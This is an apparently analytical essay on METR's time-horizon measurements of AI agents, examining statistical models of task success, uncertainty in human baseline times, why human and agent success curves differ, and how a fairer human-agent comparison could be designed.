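If the model includes a random difficulty for each task, as in the work of Moss and of Nguyen and Fithian, analysts can report separate horizons for a task of typical difficulty and for a randomly chosen task. The Moss exchange shows that such a model can easily count errors in the human times as differences in difficulty. METR's data already mark which human times were measured and which were estimated, so analysts can assume a different amount of error for each group.

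Human times need their own margins of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the growth rate is much more secure than any agent's horizon. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data can't rule out.

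A better curve and better human times still wouldn't show how success rates vary among tasks of the same length. Pranay Mahendrakar's preprint *Three hazards under one horizon* (2026) argues, in Zhao's summary, that the constant-hazard, step-by-step and log-logistic accounts describe different levels of the same data. Mahendrakar recommends running each task several times and reporting the distribution of success rates. METR did a simple version of this for GPT-5 by dividing the tasks near the model's horizon into thirds. If METR published the same breakdown for every agent and range of lengths, readers could see whether a 50% success rate comes from even odds on each task or from a mix of tasks the agent always passes and tasks it always fails.

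With six runs per task, the breakdown would be coarse. An agent with a 90% chance of passing a task passes all six runs 53% of the time, so the "always passes" group would include many tasks that the agent sometimes fails. Analysts would need to correct for this random variation before using the breakdown as a distribution of true success probabilities.

Reports could also give how often several runs of a task all succeed, as Merlet Echavarría's four-run horizon does. This figure is useful to someone who has to repeat the same task, but it doesn't measure reliability on new tasks. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, a 50% chance of four successes in a row would imply a single-run success rate of 84%. If the agent always passed or always failed each task, the single-run rate would also be 50%. Reports would have to show the four-run and single-run curves together to distinguish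 these cases.

Analysts who model agreement between runs also have to decide how it changes with task length. One of Barry's alternative fits uses the same correlation at every length. Zhao shows that if the pooled curve is log-logistic, the correlation in the frailty model generally has to rise with length.

Nguyen and Fithian also propose plotting each agent's success rate at fixed human times, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against its release date. This plot stays useful when an agent passes more than half of the longest tasks in a suite. The agent's 50% horizon is then an extrapolation, but researchers can still measure its success rate on the 16-hour tasks.

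### METR's measurements in late 2026

The leading agents METR tested had reached that point by 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the second version of the suite was nearly saturated within weeks of its release. On the same day in May, METR added an early measurement of Claude Mythos Preview and its warning about horizons above 16 hours.

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the headline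 results, which are that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

If a work week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the three curves in the table imply 80% horizons of about 13, 6 and 7 hours, respectively, and 99% horizons of about 35, 2 and 8 minutes. The figures for the second and third curves assume that newer agents have the same κ and β as in the table, which may not hold on the new tasks.

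The update also shows again how much the results depend on the kind of task. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A work-week horizon on tasks with checkable answers is therefore weak evidence of how well models would do a week of work that depends on judgment.

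The longer tasks bring back the problem of estimated human times, because people need days to complete them and measuring those times is expensive. METR already had few measured times for the longest tasks in the previous version. If the new human times are mostly estimates and contain similar errors, the pooled curve will be flatter at long lengths even if the agents fail in the same way as before. Comparisons of κ or 80% horizons between the two versions would then reflect changes in how METR timed the tasks as well as any change in the agents.

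## Do humans hold up better than agents on long tasks?

In METR's data, the success curve for people is flatter than the curves for most agents. Hamilton (2026) estimated a Weibull shape κ of about 0.37 for people, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 for leading agents. If each curve described a single task, a person with a 50% chance of getting through the first hour would, once through it, have an 82% chance of getting through the second, compared with 70% for an agent with a κ of 0.6.

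Hamilton thinks people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, while agents keep failing at random throughout. The idea came from Peto's paradox in biology. Whales have far more cells than people but don't get proportionally more cancer, probably because they evolved better ways of correcting errors. Ord also suggested in 2025 that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, and in February 2026 he still saw "some important gap" between humans and agents. But as with agents, better error correction would lower κ only if people got better at avoiding or repairing mistakes as they worked.

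### Where the human curve comes from

METR hired people to measure how long its tasks take humans, and the human success rate was a by-product. The people hired had about five years of experience on average, according to Kwa and colleagues, and worked in the same environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens. METR paid them bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other people, and discarded attempts that used forbidden AI tools.

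People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts on the very short SWAA tasks, but in 286 of 558 on the longer HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Kwa and colleagues fitted these results with the same logistic regression they used for agents and got a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours. They had expected about eight hours, because they paid people to spend up to eight hours on a task.

Ord noticed that the human success rate falls more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict. Given 50% success at 1.5 hours, a constant hazard predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but the observed rate was above 20%.

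*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares the fitted curves. GPT-5 has a longer 50% horizon than the people METR hired (137 minutes versus 98), and it does better than them on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours. On longer tasks, the human curve is higher. The human curve has a log-logistic slope β of about 0.55, compared with 0.84 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

The gap is less clear for Claude Opus 4.5, whose slope of 0.58 in the same comparison is almost the same as the human slope. But that logistic comparison used METR's fits from before the March 2026 correction, and Zhao's fits give Opus 4.5 a steeper slope. Hamilton's Weibull fits give it a κ similar to other agents'.

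### One curve for many people

Each agent has its own curve, but the human curve combines everyone METR hired. Pooling people with different constant hazards produces a curve with a falling hazard, just as pooling different tasks does. Ord raised this problem in 2025, but his 2026 essay compares the human and agent values of κ without returning to it.

In a frailty model of the human results, each person-task pair has its own constant hazard. Suppose the frailty is gamma-distributed, with a variance of 0.5 for an agent, because tasks differ, and 2 for humans, because both tasks and people differ. The table compares this example with the reported Weibull shapes, with the 50% horizon set to one hour in every case.

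| Curve | Success at 7.5 minutes | Success at 1 hour | Success at 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, Weibull with κ = 0.6 | 82% | 50% | 9% |
| Humans, Weibull with κ = 0.37 | 73% | 50% | 22% |
| Agent, constant hazards, variance 0.5 | 90% | 50% | 5% |
| Humans, constant hazards, variance 2 | 85% | 50% | 20% |

Constant hazards reproduce the reported pattern, in which humans do worse than the agent on short tasks and better on long ones. Weibull curves through the first and last columns have a κ of 0.81 for the agent and 0.56 for the humans, although the risk for the agent and for each human stays constant during a task.

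The humans in this example are worse than the agent on average, with a mean hazard of 1.5 per hour throughout a task, compared with 0.83 for the agent. They do better on eight-hour tasks because their hazards vary more, so more of those hazards are close to zero. The pooled human hazard drops below the agent's after 22 minutes of human time.

Vaupel and Yashin described the same effect in death rates. One population can have a higher death rate than another at young ages and a lower one at old ages, which demographers call a mortality crossover. The first population may age more slowly, or its frailest members may have died sooner.

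A crossover between the human and agent curves therefore depends on whom METR hires. If METR replaced its contractors with a more uniform group that had the same 50% horizon, the human curve would become steeper and the crossing point would move, even though the agents stayed the same.

The crossing point is also very sensitive to small changes in slope. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes it as a measure of progress and gives 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 444 billion minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. If people succeeded on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of the fitted 22%, the figure for Opus 4.5 would fall to 36 minutes.

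### How much could people differ?

A frailty variance of 2 is plausible in theory. If task difficulty has a variance of 0.5 and people's skill has an independent variance of 1, their product has a variance of 1.5 × 2 − 1 = 2. But the curve also depends on the shape of the frailty distribution. With separate gamma distributions for tasks and people, human success at eight hours would be 14% instead of 20%, still well above the agent's 5%.

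Differences in speed give a rough idea of how much people's skill varies. If people's personal horizons varied as much as their times on the same task in METR's data, pooling them would lower a slope of 0.84 only to about 0.78, well above the human slope of 0.55.

Differences between people would have to be much larger to explain the whole gap between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the human curve. About a sixth of people would need a horizon under ten minutes, and another sixth a horizon over 16 hours. Skill probably doesn't vary that much among experienced professionals.

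Familiarity with a codebase can affect how long people take to fix issues in it. Kwa and colleagues asked contractors to fix issues in one of METR's own code repositories and compared their times with those of the staff who maintain it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One issue took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

Few of METR's contractors would have known a task's code in advance, but some would have known the relevant tools much better than others. A security specialist might finish a security task quickly but make no progress on a machine-learning one. Kwa and colleagues report that a lack of expertise was a reason for some human failures. Such mismatches make the failure rate vary between pairings of person and task, which adds frailty beyond any general difference in skill. An agent's curve also includes mismatches, but only between that one agent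 and its tasks.

### Why people gave up

Many people stopped for reasons unrelated to whether they could do the task. METR wanted successful timings, so its payments gave people a reason to guess quickly or give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that some people got bored or were interrupted. They therefore consider the 1.5-hour human horizon artificially low.

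The effect on κ depends on which tasks people abandon. Suppose people have a constant hazard with a half-life of four hours, but also give up on 35% of tasks of every length for unrelated reasons. They would then succeed on 62% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of 90-minute tasks and 16% of eight-hour tasks. A Weibull curve through the first and last of these has a κ of 0.39, close to Hamilton's value for humans, even though the hazard is the same for every person and task.

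Now suppose that nobody gives up on a 15-minute task, but half of the people give up on an eight-hour one. The success rates are then 96% and 12.5%, which gives a κ of 1.1. The risk seems to rise during a task, although it is still constant for anyone who keeps working.

People probably abandoned long tasks more often, since the reward for moving on was greater. If so, the human curve is too low at long lengths, and motivated people would have a larger advantage there than in METR's data. But giving up could also lower κ if people often abandoned tasks of moderate length. To separate these effects, METR would need to know why each person stopped.

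An analyst can't treat people who gave up as censored, the way a medical researcher might treat a patient who moves away. Censoring is harmless only if it is unrelated to how the person was doing. A contractor who quits after two hours is often stuck, and so would have been less likely to succeed than someone who kept going.

### Tasks that humans could already do

The way METR chose its tasks also tends to raise human success. Before including a task, METR checked that at least one person could complete it, but it did not require that an agent could. It dropped five of its original 71 SWAA tasks because more than one person had failed them.

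Selecting tasks in this way can inflate the measured success rate, especially on long tasks. Suppose three people each have a 10% chance of completing a very hard task. At least one of them succeeds on 27% of such tasks, which gives METR a measured human time. The three people's average success rate on those tasks is 37%. If the human curve included only tasks with measured times, it would greatly overstate how often people succeed on tasks this hard.

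The pass mark for RE-Bench is another problem, because it is the average score of people who worked for about eight hours. Unless the scores are very lopsided, about half of those people pass, however skilled they are. RE-Bench provides seven of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in the first version of the suite. To the extent that the human curve includes these people's attempts, they keep it near 50% at eight hours, while agents have to reach the same mark, which was set without their scores.

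The conditions also differ between short and long tasks. METR's own staff were timed on the SWAA tasks, whereas contractors attempted HCAST and RE-Bench. On the fill-in-the-blank SWAA tasks, people could keep trying until they got the answer right or skipped it. On RE-Bench, people could use AI tools, which were forbidden on HCAST. A change in success between these suites can therefore reflect who did the work and under what rules, as well as how long it took.

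People's results also help determine the task lengths that METR plots those results against, whereas agents' results never affect task lengths. A person who finishes unusually quickly counts as a success and shortens the task's recorded length, while a person who runs out of time counts as a failure and leaves the length unchanged.

Very little of the evidence comes from the task lengths where humans seem to do best. According to METR, only six tasks of eight hours or more in the first version of the suite had measured human times. The human success rate of 22% at 16 hours comes from the fitted curve, at a length well beyond the eight hours that METR paid for.

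### What remains of the human advantage

People can probably do better on long tasks than METR's human curve suggests. Extended to month-long tasks, the curve predicts a success rate of only about 3%, but professionals regularly finish projects of that length. They usually know the project and can ask colleagues for help, and they lose more by giving up than METR's contractors did. METR also says that top engineers would be faster than the people it hired. But this is evidence that people have a longer horizon, not that their hazard falls faster as they work.

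The repository experiment offers a little evidence about how people and agents fail. Contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques in the code, while the models knew the tools but struggled with the codebase's wider context. A person can fix missing knowledge early by looking things up, but a poor grasp of the codebase could cause errors throughout a project. This would fit a human hazard that falls faster than an agent's.

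However, the experiment covered only a few issues and three models from 2024, the newest being o1. The agents' problems with context also appeared on short work. One issue required only simple comments in ten files and took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the models failed it in all 30 runs. A failure like this suggests that the agents found the task hard from the start, rather than getting worse as they worked.

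The fitted values of κ don't show whether people hold up better than agents on long tasks, because in Zhao's frailty model they are only lower limits on the within-task shape k. People and agents could both have a k of 1, or people could have the higher k. Some of Zhao's estimates of k from repeated runs are above 1 for the strongest agents, so these agents would hold up worse than people if the human hazard were constant. But nobody has a comparable estimate for people.

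### What a fair comparison needs

METR typically had about four attempts per task, but Zhao's method needs repeated runs by the same agent. Using attempts by different people would give the wrong answer. Suppose all tasks are equally hard, each person has a constant hazard, and people's frailties have a gamma distribution with a variance of 1. At the one-hour horizon, two different people both succeed 25% of the time, which is how often one person succeeds at three hours. From this threefold difference in task length, Zhao's formula would give a k of 0.63, wrongly implying that the hazard falls during the task.

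A person who repeats a task will remember the solution, so researchers would need parallel tasks, with different content but the same length and kind of work. For example, a programmer could write four conversion scripts for four different data formats. People may improve with practice from one script to the next, so researchers should vary the order. Agents should attempt the same sets of tasks, so that people and agents face the same variation in content.

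Several people should attempt each task, and each person should attempt tasks of several lengths. Analysts could then give every task a difficulty aᵢ and every person a skill bⱼ, and model the chance that person j passes task i as

pᵢⱼ = exp(−exp(aᵢ − bⱼ) · (tᵢ/s)^k)

Here tᵢ is the task's human time, s is a fixed scale, and k can differ between people and agents. Nguyen and Fithian's model already has similar terms for AI systems and tasks. The human version would also need a term for how well a person's expertise suits each kind of task, which we can estimate from the parallel tasks.

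Like the two-run method, this model can't distinguish between a failure risk that rises during a task and longer tasks being harder per minute. To separate the two, people would also have to attempt staged projects like those proposed for agents.

Researchers should measure task lengths using times from a separate group, so that the people in the comparison don't influence the lengths of their own tasks. They should assign tasks instead of letting people choose, and pay by the hour so that no one earns more by giving up. They should also record when and why each person stops.

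If 30 people each attempted four one-hour and four four-hour tasks, that would be 600 hours of work, compared with the 2,529 hours that METR's original human attempts took. But 120 attempts at each length would measure a success rate of 50% only to within about nine percentage points, even if all the attempts were independent. If people and agents both had one-hour horizons, the reported values of κ would predict that people succeed on 31% of four-hour tasks and agents on 20%. Measuring that 11-point gap reliably would probably take several times as many attempts.
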